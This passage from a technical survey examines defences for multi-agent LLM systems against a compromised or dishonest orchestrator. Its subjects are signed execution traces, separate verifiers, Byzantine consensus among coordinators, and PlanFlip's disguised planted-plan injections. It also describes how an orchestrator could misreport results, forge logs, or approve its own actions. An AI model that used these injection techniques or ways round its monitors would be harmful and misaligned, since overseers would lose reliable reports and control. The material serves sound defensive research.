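The main objection to all these designs is that they replace one trusted component with another. An attacker who takes over SecureClaw's executor can send any email, just as one who controls the orchestrator of an undefended assistant can. The list of trusted parts can also be long. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker program that holds the authority to change cloud systems, so that agents have no passwords or keys of their own. Before each change, the broker checks a signed certificate against the exact request and then creates a short-lived credential for that change alone. Its guarantee depends on the broker's own environment, several signing keys, a revocation service, a log and the cloud provider's identity system, and on the cloud platform rejecting changes from anyone else.

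Parts such as the executor are easier to trust than the orchestrator. The executor has one narrow job and follows fixed rules, so a developer can read its code, test each rule and prove what follows if the code is correct, which nobody can do for an LLM. Planted text also can't make the executor ignore a fingerprint that doesn't match.

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, other researchers found that CaMeL's interpreter can label a value as trusted even when the value depends on an untrusted condition. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so planted data might in some cases still influence an instruction. Trusted software can therefore still have flaws. But the researchers could identify the exact rule that was missing, and a developer can fix it for every future input, whereas training an LLM to resist one attack doesn't ensure that it will resist the next.

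An executor is separate from the orchestrator only if it runs in its own environment and the orchestrator has no other route to the email service. *AgentKernel* criticises governance tools that run their policy engine in the same process as the agent, because a compromise of that process can affect both.

Inspection by the developer does not solve the problem that the system's owner may have interests that conflict with the user's. The travel website that earns commission could install a flawless gateway and write a policy that permits only hotels paying commission. The traveller would then have to trust a different program belonging to the same website. Moving trust to a small program helps people who can inspect the program and its policy, or who have reason to trust whoever does.

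### When the policy needs judgement

Fixed rules cannot easily check whether an email's recipient is the person the manager meant, or whether a summary is too detailed for the payroll office. In SecureClaw's tests, all four successful AgentDojo attacks stayed within the policy, and the executor worked correctly each time. Three involved either a recipient or other party chosen by the attacker, or a missing piece of context. The fourth applied a permitted change to the wrong object.

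Developers can turn some of these judgements into rules. For example, the personnel assistant could allow an email only if the manager named the recipient in the request. This would stop most attempts to divert data, but it would also block a legitimate request to email "whoever handles Mark's pay". Each rule also makes the policy longer and harder to check, which weakens the argument that the trusted part is simple.

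The remaining judgements need a person, who may have too many requests to review properly, or another LLM, which brings back the original weakness. He and Yu keep their broker simple by having several validators judge beforehand whether a proposed change is safe. They acknowledge that attackers may compromise individual validators and that the validators may share a model's biases. If the validators approve a harmful change, the broker will verify the certificate correctly and carry out the change.

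Kaer's output check is a better compromise. Its LLM can only accept a result or choose from a fixed list of objections, so an attacker who fools it gains little beyond what a dishonest worker could already do. A gateway could use an LLM in the same way, letting it veto actions that the fixed rules allow but not approve actions that they forbid. The LLM's mistakes would then prevent some tasks from being completed, but would not widen anyone's permissions.

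Even a veto does little to control the final answer, because every task requires one and the orchestrator must be free to write it. In SecureClaw's AgentLeak tests, 15 of the 16 remaining leaks were in final answers. A dishonest orchestrator can also misreport a worker's result without additional permission, and a gateway will detect this only if it compares the answer with the worker's report.

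## Checking what the orchestrator did

Comparing the orchestrator's answer with the workers' reports requires copies of those reports that the orchestrator could not have changed, which signed records can provide. A separate program or another LLM can make the comparison. It can also check the plan before work begins. Workers can help by refusing instructions that look wrong. The table shows what each check can do about each of the six duties.

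| Duty | Signed records | Independent verifiers | Workers' own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful planning | Preserve the request and the subtasks | Can compare the plan with the request | Can refuse an openly harmful subtask |
| Fair choice of workers | Show who got the work, but not who else could have done it | Can apply a rule, if someone has defined a fair choice | Cannot see the alternatives |
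| Truthful instruction | Preserve the wording of each instruction | Can compare the instruction with the request | Can reject a claim only with contrary evidence |
| Limited delegation of authority | Show what data each worker received | Can check data and permissions against fixed rules | Can report or ignore anything it does not need |
| Faithful combination of results | Preserve the workers' replies | Can compare the answer with the replies | Normally never sees the answer |
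| Truthful reporting and logging | Reveal altered records and some missing ones | Can notice a skipped check, if the log is intact | Can supply its own copies of messages |

### How signed records work

A digital signature is a code that an agent calculates from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and nobody can realistically find two different texts with the same hash.

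*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* describes a protocol called Verified Execution Trace, which combines signatures and hashes. The protocol is meant for systems without an orchestrator, but it also works in a star topology because one agent can handle several steps. In the personnel assistant, the request about Mark would produce the following records.

1. The personnel manager signs the request, together with a task number, a deadline and a list of the agents allowed to work on it.
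2. The orchestrator signs its question to the database agent and includes the hash of the manager's message.
3. The database agent signs its reply, "Engineering", and includes the hash of the question.
4. The orchestrator signs its instruction to the email agent, and the email agent signs its confirmation, each with the hash of the message before.
5. The orchestrator signs the final answer and sends the manager the whole chain.

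In symbols, the message from agent $A_i$ to agent $A_{i+1}$ at step $i$ is

$$m_i = (\text{ID}, ts_i, i, D, A_i, A_{i+1}, Q_c, Q_r, \mathcal{P}, H(m_{i-1})).$$

Here ID is the task number, $ts_i$ is the time, $D$ is the deadline and $\mathcal{P}$ is the list of allowed agents. $Q_c$ is the work $A_i$ has just completed, $Q_r$ is the work it is handing over, and $H(m_{i-1})$ is the hash of the previous message. If anyone later changes "Engineering" to "Sales" in the database agent's reply, the reply no longer matches its signature or the hash in the next message.

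Each message is sent with all the earlier ones, so the receiver can check every signature and hash in the chain before it starts work. It also checks the deadline, the list of allowed agents and whether it has already handled this step.

The email agent would therefore see the manager's original request as well as the orchestrator's instruction, much more than a worker in a star normally sees. But the chain passes data to workers that don't need it. If an earlier step had returned Mark's social security number, every later worker would receive it, which conflicts with the duty of limited delegation.

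### What the trace detects

The protocol's guarantees assume that users are honest, that a trusted auditor checks the records, and that malicious agents do not collude. They also assume that each public key belongs to the right agent and that messages between honest agents arrive.

Under these assumptions, an attacker cannot alter an honest agent's message, or change what came before it, without the auditor noticing. The auditor can also catch an agent that tells different parties different things. If the orchestrator signs two versions of the same step, one for the email agent and one for the manager, the two signatures together prove that it is malicious. To obtain both, the auditor can ask every allowed agent for its copies.

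If a task stalls between the orchestrator and the database agent, the records cannot show whether the orchestrator sent a faulty message or the database agent ignored a good one. The auditor therefore blames both and looks for a pattern over time. In a star network, the orchestrator is at one end of every link, so repeated failures with many different workers would point to the orchestrator.

An agent can also do harm while following the protocol. To catch this, the auditor gives the trace to an LLM, which reads what each agent received, did and passed on. In tests on 13 kinds of attack against teams of four agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol, the auditor included the malicious agent among its suspects 98% of the time. Signature and hash checks caught four kinds of attack during the run and left two suspects each time. The LLM handled the other nine and always named one agent. It named the right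 agent least often when the malicious agent passed on a false intermediate result (83%) or kept choosing the least capable agent for the next step (92%). These two attacks are much like what an orchestrator would do if it combined results unfaithfully or chose workers unfairly.

The auditor was told that exactly one agent was malicious and had to name one, even if none looked suspicious, so the 98% doesn't measure how often it would accuse an innocent agent. A random choice among four agents would be right a quarter of the time. The auditor is therefore useful for finding a culprit after a known attack, but the tests don't justify running it on every task and believing its accusations.

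One result also transfers poorly to orchestrated systems. The hash checks caught an attacker every time it rewrote the user's task to appoint itself coordinator, because the rewrite changed the original request. A dishonest orchestrator is already the coordinator, so it can leave the signed request intact and send the workers a bad subtask.

The protocol's signing and checking took negligible time compared with the LLM calls, even when every agent checked the whole chain. An audit by the LLM took about 3.3 seconds, for tasks that took around 45 seconds.

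### Keeping the key away from the LLM

In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, the LLM never holds a signing key. The software that runs the LLM hashes the exact output it releases and signs a record containing that hash. A misled or misaligned orchestrator can write a false answer, but it cannot then produce a signed record showing that it gave a different one. This protection does not hold against a dishonest deployer, who controls both the software and the key.

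The design also covers handovers between companies. Suppose a thief steals the signing key of a hotel chain's booking agent and creates a false record of the travel website ordering a booking. In two simpler designs, only the company receiving the work signs the handover, so anyone checking the forged record would accept it. The recommended design requires both companies to sign. This protects an honest orchestrator from a false accusation and makes it hard for a dishonest one to deny a handover that its company signed. An attacker with both keys can still forge the handover, and the delegation fails if the website isn't online to sign.

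In a test of 30 tasks per design, the average time rose from 771 milliseconds without records to 813 with double-signed records. The simpler design with single-signed records averaged 826, so much of the difference was probably ordinary variation. Creating and checking the double-signed records took about 28 milliseconds.

### What a signature cannot establish

Signing every message in a multi-agent system does not prevent the orchestrator from making false reports. Zhang and colleagues explain why in their paper on EvidenceNet, a system that checks changes to computer networks. Signatures can identify who issued a report and reveal later changes to it, but they "cannot establish that the issuer reported the network state truthfully". For example, a hijacked router could sign a plausible but false report of the network state.

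An orchestrator might tell a booking agent that the traveller accepted a non-refundable rate. The orchestrator's signature on that message proves only that it made the claim. An auditor who compares the claim with the traveller's signed request for free cancellation has evidence that the orchestrator lied. If the orchestrator instead claims that it picked the best agent for the job, the records may contain nothing to check this against.

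A trace also contains only what agents put into it. An email agent that secretly sends a second message can leave that message out and still produce a valid chain. If the travel website holds the keys of the orchestrator and all the workers, it can sign a consistent account of searches that never happened. The assumption that malicious agents do not collude rules this out in theory, but it is a poor one when one company owns every agent.

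Checking the result directly helps with some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues replayed 45 recorded series of router commands on fresh test networks, and the networks worked as intended afterward in 32 cases. The commands and the routers' immediate responses were not enough to identify those cases, and a checker that saw only this information rejected all 45. EvidenceNet queried the routers after the changes and classified every case correctly.

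Evidence of origin still mattered. In another test, the researchers prepared 27 sets of observations that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, contained a substituted record or were out of date. A checker that read only the content accepted all 27, while EvidenceNet's fixed rules on source and age rejected them all. For the personnel assistant, the company would similarly check the payroll office's mail server to see whether the message arrived, as well as keeping a signed copy of the email agent's confirmation. The company would then have to trust the mail server too.

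### Why an orchestrator should not approve its own work

Records only help if someone other than the orchestrator checks them. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) proposes separating the agents that act from the verifiers that check them. Each operation has a contract that precisely lists the inputs it needs and the conditions that must hold before and after it. In the personnel assistant, the contract for sending an email might require the recipient to appear in the manager's request.

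An agent proposes an action, and a verifier checks the proposal against the contract. After the agent acts, a verifier checks the outcome. Each verifier is responsible for one contract, which it receives from outside and identifies by its hash. Ordinary programs must perform the structural checks, such as confirming that the contract is the right one and that the output has the right format.

ElBendary considers three ways a compromised orchestrator in such a system might try to approve its own actions or suppress a verifier's decision, and argues that none of them would work.

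- **Approving itself.** The orchestrator counts as an acting agent, and no agent may both act and verify. Someone else's verifier is therefore responsible for every operation it performs.
- **Replacing the verifier.** If the replacement uses a different contract, its hash does not match and the system alerts a human. If it uses the same contract and follows the rules for verifiers, it makes the same checks as the original, so the orchestrator gains nothing.
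- **Skipping the check.** Every check leaves an entry in the log. A skipped check leaves a gap, which later verifiers can notice.

The argument about replacement assumes that the new verifier follows the architecture's rules, but a dishonest orchestrator might install a program that presents the correct contract and then approves everything. ElBendary requires every verifier's deployment to be traceable to a person or legal entity, which would help to find the culprit but might not stop the attack. A developer can prevent this by not allowing the orchestrator to install verifiers.

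The argument about skipped checks depends on logs that no agent, including the orchestrator, can alter. If the orchestrator can write to the log, it can add the missing approval. ElBendary states this condition and leaves the design of such logs to future work. Signed, linked records could partly meet the condition if the verifiers sign their own entries and the orchestrator does not hold their keys.

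ElBendary offers these points as correctness arguments, not formal proofs, and has not tested the architecture. A worked example on screening job applications illustrates the architecture but contains no measurements. Separating the roles is still sound advice, and it limits the damage from a bad verifier to the one contract that verifier checks.

A contract covers some duties much better than others. It can list the data that a worker may receive and the steps that every task must include. ElBendary leaves matters of judgement, such as whether the choice of hotel was fair, to a separate layer that may use LLMs.

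### Planted planning material

*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) tested what happens when an LLM checks another LLM's plan. The system had a planner, an executor that carried out the plan, and a critic that judged whether the work still matched the user's goal. All three ran on the same model. An attacker could add text to the planner's input, for example through a web page or a tool's response, but could not change the user's request.

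Wang disguised the planted text as ordinary material in four ways.

- A retrieved document claimed that the user had since clarified the goal, and gave a different one.
- A compliance tool demanded an extra step at the start of every plan.
- A knowledge base supplied false facts.
- A configuration notice, supposedly from an orchestrator higher up, gave the planner a new role and new restrictions.

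None of the planted texts used typical attack phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and a keyword filter caught none of them. A single planted text could affect every later step, because the other agents worked from the plan.

The study covered nine models and 3,479 runs on four kinds of task: financial reports, medical information, programming and travel. Wang compared the plans with and without planted text by counting how many steps one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one plan into the other, scaled from 0 for identical plans to 1 for completely different ones. The table shows averages for four of the models, with the attacked plans averaged over all four attacks.

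| Model | Attacked plans that the critic flagged | Change in the plan without an attack | Change in the plan under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Wang's "attack success rate" is the share in the first column of figures. The name is confusing because an attack counts as a success only if the critic catches it. Wang concludes from GPT-5's 68%, the highest rate of the nine, that more capable models are more vulnerable. The figure is better evidence that GPT-5's critic objected often, since it also flagged 52% of GPT-5's travel plans when there had been no attack.

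### A critic with the same blind spot

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B are the worrying cases because their plans changed considerably under attack, but their critics approved almost all of the changed plans. To find out whether the changes did any harm, Wang had DeepSeek-V3.1 score 200 of these runs from 0 to 1 for how well the plan fitted the goal. Plans made without an attack scored 1.00. Attacked plans that the critic had approved averaged 0.80 with GPT-4o and 0.68 with Llama.

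Wang attributes this to the planner and critic sharing a model. A planted step that seems plausible to the planner also seems plausible to the critic, so adding the critic gives little protection. This explanation is reasonable for GPT-4o, which caught at most 10% of the attacks of each kind when Wang asked it to criticise its own plans directly.

The explanation is weaker for Llama. According to the paper's text, Llama's self-criticism caught nothing, but the detailed results show detection rates between 30% and 100%, depending on the attack. Llama also served as a second judge of the 200 runs, and its scores closely matched those from DeepSeek-V3.1, so it could apparently recognise damage in plans by another copy of itself when asked differently. The wording of the critic's task may matter as much as the choice of model.

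Sharing a model is nevertheless common. In the multi-agent feature of OpenAI's developer service, subagents use the same model as the main agent, so a developer who adds a subagent to check the plan gets the kind of critic that Wang tested.

### Two ways to check a plan

Wang proposes two defences, GoalAnchorCheck and CrossAgentConsensus. GoalAnchorCheck uses the planner's own model to score how closely each subtask relates to the user's goal and flags the plan if the average score is below 0.4. CrossAgentConsensus uses a model from a different family to write a second plan for the same goal, without access to the planted text. It flags the original plan if the two plans differ by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average share of attacked plans that each defence flagged.

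| Model | Check against the goal | Comparison with another model's plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 100% |

The comparison did much better where the critic had failed. But its 100% detection rate for DeepSeek-R1 consisted entirely of false alarms, because the attacks had not changed any of that model's plans. Faithful plans can differ, so a defence that flags any large difference will flag good plans as well as bad ones. Wang reports no false-alarm rate for either defence, so the high detection rates do not show whether a company could use either one.

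Both defences can also miss a small change. Suppose the personnel assistant's plan has a lookup, an email to payroll and an added email to an outsider. If the two proper steps each score 1 for relevance and the added one scores 0, the average is 0.67, well above the minimum. The altered plan differs from a correct two-step plan by one step in three, or 0.33, which is within the maximum allowed. Checking each step separately would be better at catching a single malicious addition.

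Comparing plans still has an advantage over most defences against planted text because it does not depend on why the orchestrator went wrong, so it could also catch a compromised or misaligned orchestrator. For this to work, the second model has to receive the request directly from the user, since an orchestrator that passes it on could leave out the same condition for both planners. A program outside the orchestrator's control also has to compare the plans.

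These checks mainly cover faithful planning. A verifier could check the final answer the same way, by having a different model combine the workers' signed reports, but PlanFlip did not test this.

### Rules for agents that take orders from agents

Workers are LLMs too, and their developers train them to decide whose instructions to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to do this. In the document, an "operator" is a company or person that builds a service with Claude, and a "user" is whoever talks to that service. When one copy of Claude directs others, it acts as operator, user or both for each subagent. Whether something counts as an operator or a user depends on its role in the conversation, not on whether it is a human or an AI.

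A subagent should treat its orchestrator roughly as an employee treats a manager, with considerable but not unconditional trust. It can follow an unusual, unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt it deserves, and some instructions have no possible justification.

The orchestrator should treat subagents' reports as information, like a document or a search result. It should take any command in a report as a fact about what the text contains, not as an instruction to follow. An orchestrator that followed this rule perfectly would not have emailed the social security numbers in OMNI-LEAK, because the request to send them came from a subagent.

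These rules protect an orchestrator from its workers far better than they protect workers from a dishonest orchestrator. They do not prevent boundary laundering, because planted text that gets past the orchestrator reaches the next worker as the orchestrator's own instruction.

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a chain of command in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users have different levels of authority. Developers and users can change default rules but cannot override hard rules, such as those against contributing to catastrophic or physical harm. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require a refusal or a limited, safe answer.

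Under the Model Spec, which OpenAI reorganised in October 2026, instructions are still usually the clearest sign of what people want, within firm limits set by the company. An orchestrator is not OpenAI, a developer or a human user, so its authority over a worker presumably must come from the people it works for. The worker usually cannot check whether those people wanted what the orchestrator asks for.

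Both companies describe these as goals that their models do not always meet. OpenAI also published tests that measure how closely its models follow the Spec. It notes that a model can learn the right behaviour in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

### What a worker can and cannot refuse

A worker can refuse an obviously harmful instruction, such as one to write ransomware. It can also ask for confirmation before an action it cannot undo. The Model Spec's guidance on side effects favours reversible actions, proportionate steps and few unpleasant surprises. A worker told to delete every directory named "cache" could apply all of this without knowing the rest of the task. If it received a traveller's whole history for a question about room prices, it could leave the history unread and report that it had received more data than it needed.

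Its judgement fails when the harm depends on something it cannot see, such as a condition missing from the plan, an agent the orchestrator did not choose, or the other parts of a harmful task that has been split up.

OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit for models in general. A model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, which rarely shows the user's full situation or what will happen to the model's output. A worker is in a worse position, because a dishonest orchestrator can add a false approval to any instruction that seems risky.

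Stricter workers would not solve this. A booking agent that demanded proof for every claim would delay a lot of ordinary work, since most orchestrators are presumably telling the truth. The constitution explicitly treats excessive caution as a drawback, which is reasonable for a general assistant but means that a dishonest orchestrator with a plausible story could deceive a worker.

Giving workers better evidence is more promising. If the booking agent received the traveller's signed request, it could see the condition about free cancellation and refuse the non-refundable rate. The agent would not need the whole request, which might reveal the traveller's history or other plans. A booking form could put each of the traveller's conditions in a separate signed field and attach the cancellation rule to every booking instruction. The form would have to select which fields to attach, because the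 orchestrator could leave out any condition it had dropped from its plan.

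## Dividing the coordinator's role among several agents

Signed requests and separate verifiers still leave one agent to write the plan and the final answer. A developer can instead divide the orchestrator's job among several coordinator agents so that none can decide the outcome alone. Computer scientists worked on this arrangement long before LLMs existed, for machines that had to keep running when some parts failed.

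### The Byzantine generals problem

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) presented the basic difficulty as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can also send messages to each other. Any of them may be a traitor, including the commander. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- Agreement: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- Obedience: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the commander's order.

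"The Byzantine Generals Problem" requires loyal lieutenants to agree even when the commander sends them different orders. If the commander is an orchestrator and the lieutenants are its workers, this threat model does not assume an honest orchestrator.

Three parties cannot tolerate one traitor if messages are unsigned, because a lieutenant can then lie about what the commander ordered. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Obedience requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports its order. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so it must attack again. By the same argument, Lieutenant 2 must follow its own order and retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants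 fail to agree.

With one commander and three lieutenants, the loyal parties can agree on an order even if one of the four is a traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order it received, then follows the majority of the one order it received and the two reported to it. It treats a missing order as "retreat".

| Traitor | Commander's orders to Lieutenants 1, 2 and 3 | What each loyal lieutenant holds | Result |
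|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | Attack, attack, attack | Attack, attack, and whatever Lieutenant 3 claims | Both loyal lieutenants attack |
| Commander | Attack, attack, retreat | Attack, attack, retreat | All three attack |
| Commander | Attack, retreat, no order | Attack, retreat, retreat | All three retreat |

In general, coping with $f$ traitors requires at least $3f + 1$ parties. If $3f$ were enough, three generals could cope with one traitor by each simulating $f$ parties, which is impossible. With $3f + 1$ parties, the lieutenants repeat the exchange of reports for a total of $f + 1$ rounds of messages. The number of messages grows quickly, from 9 per order with four parties and one possible traitor to 156 with seven parties and two possible traitors.

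Signatures make the problem easier, because a traitor can no longer forge an order from a loyal commander. If a traitorous commander sends conflicting orders, the lieutenants show each other their copies and find the commander's signature on both. They all apply the same fixed rule, such as retreating whenever orders conflict. Three parties are enough to cope with one traitor, and a longer version of the method works for any number.

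Dividing the orchestrator's role among several agents requires communication links that a star network does not have. Lamport and colleagues point out that agreement is impossible to guarantee if two loyal lieutenants can communicate only through traitors. All the workers in a star network are in that position when the orchestrator is dishonest, because they can communicate only through it.

Agreement also does not make an order good. A traitorous commander can satisfy both conditions by sending everyone into the same ambush. To prevent this, every general has to contribute an opinion, and the group has to combine them. Lamport and colleagues wanted to ensure that a few traitors could not make the others adopt a bad plan, but they called this goal "hard to formalize" because it requires an exact definition of a bad plan. They could avoid defining one for a choice between attacking and retreating,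 because a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither option is clearly bad. This argument covers a choice between two options, whereas an orchestrator chooses among far more.

### Replacing a trusted party with a protocol

Secure multiparty computation is the classic way for several parties to do a calculation together without trusting anyone to do it for them. Suppose three colleagues want to know their average salary without revealing their individual salaries. Each splits their salary into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the other two. Each then adds up the three numbers they hold and announces the total. The three totals add up to the sum of the salaries, which they divide by three to get the average, so they don't need a trusted outsider to collect the salaries.

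This simple version works only if everyone follows the procedure. *How to Play Any Mental Game* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) gives a much more general method, which turns the description of any game with hidden information into a protocol for playing it. The protocol provably leaks no partial information as long as most players are honest.

The method needs an exact description of what to compute. Such a description exists for counting votes and for the arithmetic in SecMAS, which compares several workers' replies but leaves one manager in charge. Nobody can write one for splitting a task sensibly, because it would have to define a function that turns every request into its correct plan. Several coordinators could in principle run an LLM's own calculations inside such a protocol, with enormous overhead. This would show that nobody had tampered with the LLM's output, but if a planted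 instruction misled the LLM, the protocol would reliably produce the resulting bad plan.

### Leaders that take turns

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) adapted the older ideas to LLMs in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network*. In their system, Trusted MultiLLMN, the model that receives a request leads the group for that request. The leader writes an answer and sends it to the other models. Each writes its own answer and votes for the leader's unless its own is better. If the votes in favour carry more than two-thirds of the total weight, the leader asks for another round of confirmations, and the answer becomes final.

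The proofs assume that at most $f$ of $3f + 1$ models are faulty. They also depend on the voting weights, which the leader sets based on its own assessment of the other models' quality and trustworthiness. A malicious leader could presumably give colluding models more weight, so this design doesn't fully remove the leader's power over the vote.

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) raise two other objections to leaders. If there are several hostile leaders in a row, the group has to start again after each one, and every attempt involves slow LLM calls. A mediocre answer can also win. With seven agents and a simple majority rule, the fourth-best answer passes if its author is the leader, because the three agents with worse answers vote for it.

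### Judging several answers in parallel

Jo and Park's alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader. The user sends the question to every worker, and each worker answers independently. A separate group of evaluators scores every answer on five criteria, such as whether it invents facts or contradicts itself. The evaluators exchange scores, calculate a combined score for each answer and send the highest-scoring answer to the user. The user can then check that most evaluators sent the same one.

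The combined score is a geometric median. If $A_i^k$ is the list of five scores that evaluator $k$ gives to answer $i$, the geometric median is the list $z$ with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' lists:

$$s_i = \arg\min_z \sum_k \lVert z - A_i^k \rVert.$$

Like an ordinary median, the combined score moves little when a few values are extreme. In one example, eight honest evaluators gave the best answer total scores between 66 and 100, and a hostile one gave it 0. The combined score was 88, while the average would have been 79.

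The researchers tested DecentLLMs on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. It got 71 right, compared with 64 for a system whose leader needs two-thirds of the votes and 50 for one whose leader needs a majority. The comparison puts leader-based systems at a disadvantage because the researchers assumed that the leader always proposed roughly the worst answer that could still pass.

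DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach agreement, regardless of how many agents were hostile. In systems with leaders, the time rose almost in proportion to the number of hostile agents, assuming that the hostile ones always led first. DecentLLMs therefore has predictable timing, but almost four minutes is a long wait for one answer.

To find the system's limit, the researchers took one question with eight honest evaluators and added hostile evaluators, which gave full marks to a hostile worker and none to the honest workers. The system chose an honest worker's answer with six hostile evaluators but the hostile worker's answer with seven, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. Some honest answers scored below the hostile one with only three hostile evaluators. The hostile worker was easy to spot because it inserted advertisements and changed numbers. The honest evaluators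 were also unreliable. In the example above, they gave an incorrect answer a combined score of 83 and a correct one only 56.

### Letting each receiver judge

Instead of being scored by evaluators, agents can state how confident they are. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. Their method, CP-WBFT, gives more weight to more confident agents, and they reported that it could find the right answer even when six of the seven agents were hostile. But they tested it on only ten hand-picked questions per task, and the "hostile" agents seem to have been weaker models making mistakes, which are easier to outweigh than deliberate lies.

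The results of CP-WBFT also depend on which agent is at the centre. One version, which reads confidence from a model's internal activity, was tested on a star of seven agents with only one honest agent. The honest agent brought all the others to the right answer when it was at the hub, but only two of the seven got it right when the honest agent was at an outer position.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) criticises three earlier methods. It argues that a hostile agent can defeat CP-WBFT by lying about its confidence, and that Trusted MultiLLMN uses a lot of resources when one hostile leader follows another. DecentLLMs is fragile when evaluators' scores vary widely, and it requires every evaluator to be connected to every worker.

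In Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), no agent relies on another's confidence. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. The agents then repeat the following steps for $T$ rounds.

1. Each agent sends its answer to its neighbours in the network.
2. It scores every answer it receives, using its own LLM.
3. It looks at the answers that scored below its own and discards up to $F$ of them, starting with the lowest.
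4. It writes a new answer from its old one and the answers that remain.

The method assumes that each reliable agent has at most $F$ unreliable neighbours. The network must also be "$(F+1)$-robust", meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $F + 1$ or more neighbours outside that group. Every agent then has some answers left after discarding $F$, and the discarding cannot cut the network into isolated parts. A star fails this test even for $F = 1$, because if the two groups are two single workers, one of them would need two neighbours, and each has only the orchestrator.

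Lee and colleagues tested SAC mainly with seven agents, six rounds and $F = 3$. Most tests used four strong models, two weak ones and one attacker that gave a weak model's answers and claimed full confidence. The test with GPT-5.6 Sol used three attackers and no weak models. The table shows results for fully connected networks. The last two columns give the share of questions on which most of the honest agents ended up with the right answer.

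| Questions | Strong model | Strong agents before any exchange | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from MATH | GPT-4o mini | 81% | 49% | 78% |
| 30 on common sense | GPT-5 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Qwen3-4B Thinking | 74% | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT-25 (mathematics) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

SAC clearly resists false confidence much better than CP-WBFT does, but it is less clear that agents gain by using it. In the last row, the four honest agents each began with the right answer to every question, so an ordinary vote among all seven agents would have been right every time. SAC's six rounds of exchange made the result slightly worse and took 91 LLM calls per question, since SAC needs $n(1 + 2T)$ calls for $n$ agents and $T$ rounds.

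The tests with nine agents gave similar results, but all the tests used one kind of attacker and questions with checkable answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well agents score each other's answers. An agent that is confidently wrong may discard the correct answers and keep its own.

### Running the protocol in code

Classical theorems about agreement assume that honest parties carry out the procedure exactly, but LLMs often do not. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of agents try to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer any number, yet with no hostile agents present, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. The rate fell from 47% with four agents to 33% with sixteen. With the larger of the two models, just mentioning that hostile agents might be present lowered the rate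 from 75% to 59%. Most failed groups ran out of time, and few agreed on a wrong value.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) describes a simple remedy for hostile agents in a similar game. Ordinary code removed the $B$ highest and $B$ lowest numbers from the other agents' proposals before each honest agent saw them, where $B$ is the number of hostile agents. With 15 honest agents and 4 hostile ones, the honest agents agreed in all 10 runs with this filter and in 3 of 10 without it. The filter also worked when the developer overestimated $B$.

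Both studies used small models, and stronger ones would probably agree more often. The filter's success is still a good reason to have code do the counting and filtering. The filter worked because numbers, unlike plans, have a highest and a lowest value. Anand and Pappas leave agreement on plans to future work.

### Four coordinators with the same weakness

Suppose a company runs four coordinators, each of which falls for a planted instruction with probability 0.05. Four is the smallest number that can cope with one traitor, so the system is at risk when two or more fail. If the failures are independent, the probability is

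$$1 - 0.95^4 - 4 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.014.$$

This is much lower than the 5% risk with one coordinator. But if all four run on the same model and the same text can manipulate them all, they fail together 5% of the time, so the three extra coordinators the company paid for don't reduce the risk.

Real systems are probably somewhere in between. In the table below, some of each coordinator's failures come from a shared cause that affects all four at once, and the rest are independent. Each coordinator still fails 5% of the time overall.

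| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that two or more fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% |
| One in five | 1.9% |
| Half | 2.9% |
| All | 5.0% |

Adding coordinators or requiring more votes helps only against independent failures. If each coordinator fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, a group of seven that can tolerate two failures would be defeated about 0.4% of the time. Four coordinators that had to approve an action unanimously would let a bad one through about six times in a million. If a fully shared weakness made all the coordinators fail together, both figures would be 5%.

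*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general formula for this effect. If $\gamma$ is the correlation between any two votes, $n$ voters are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

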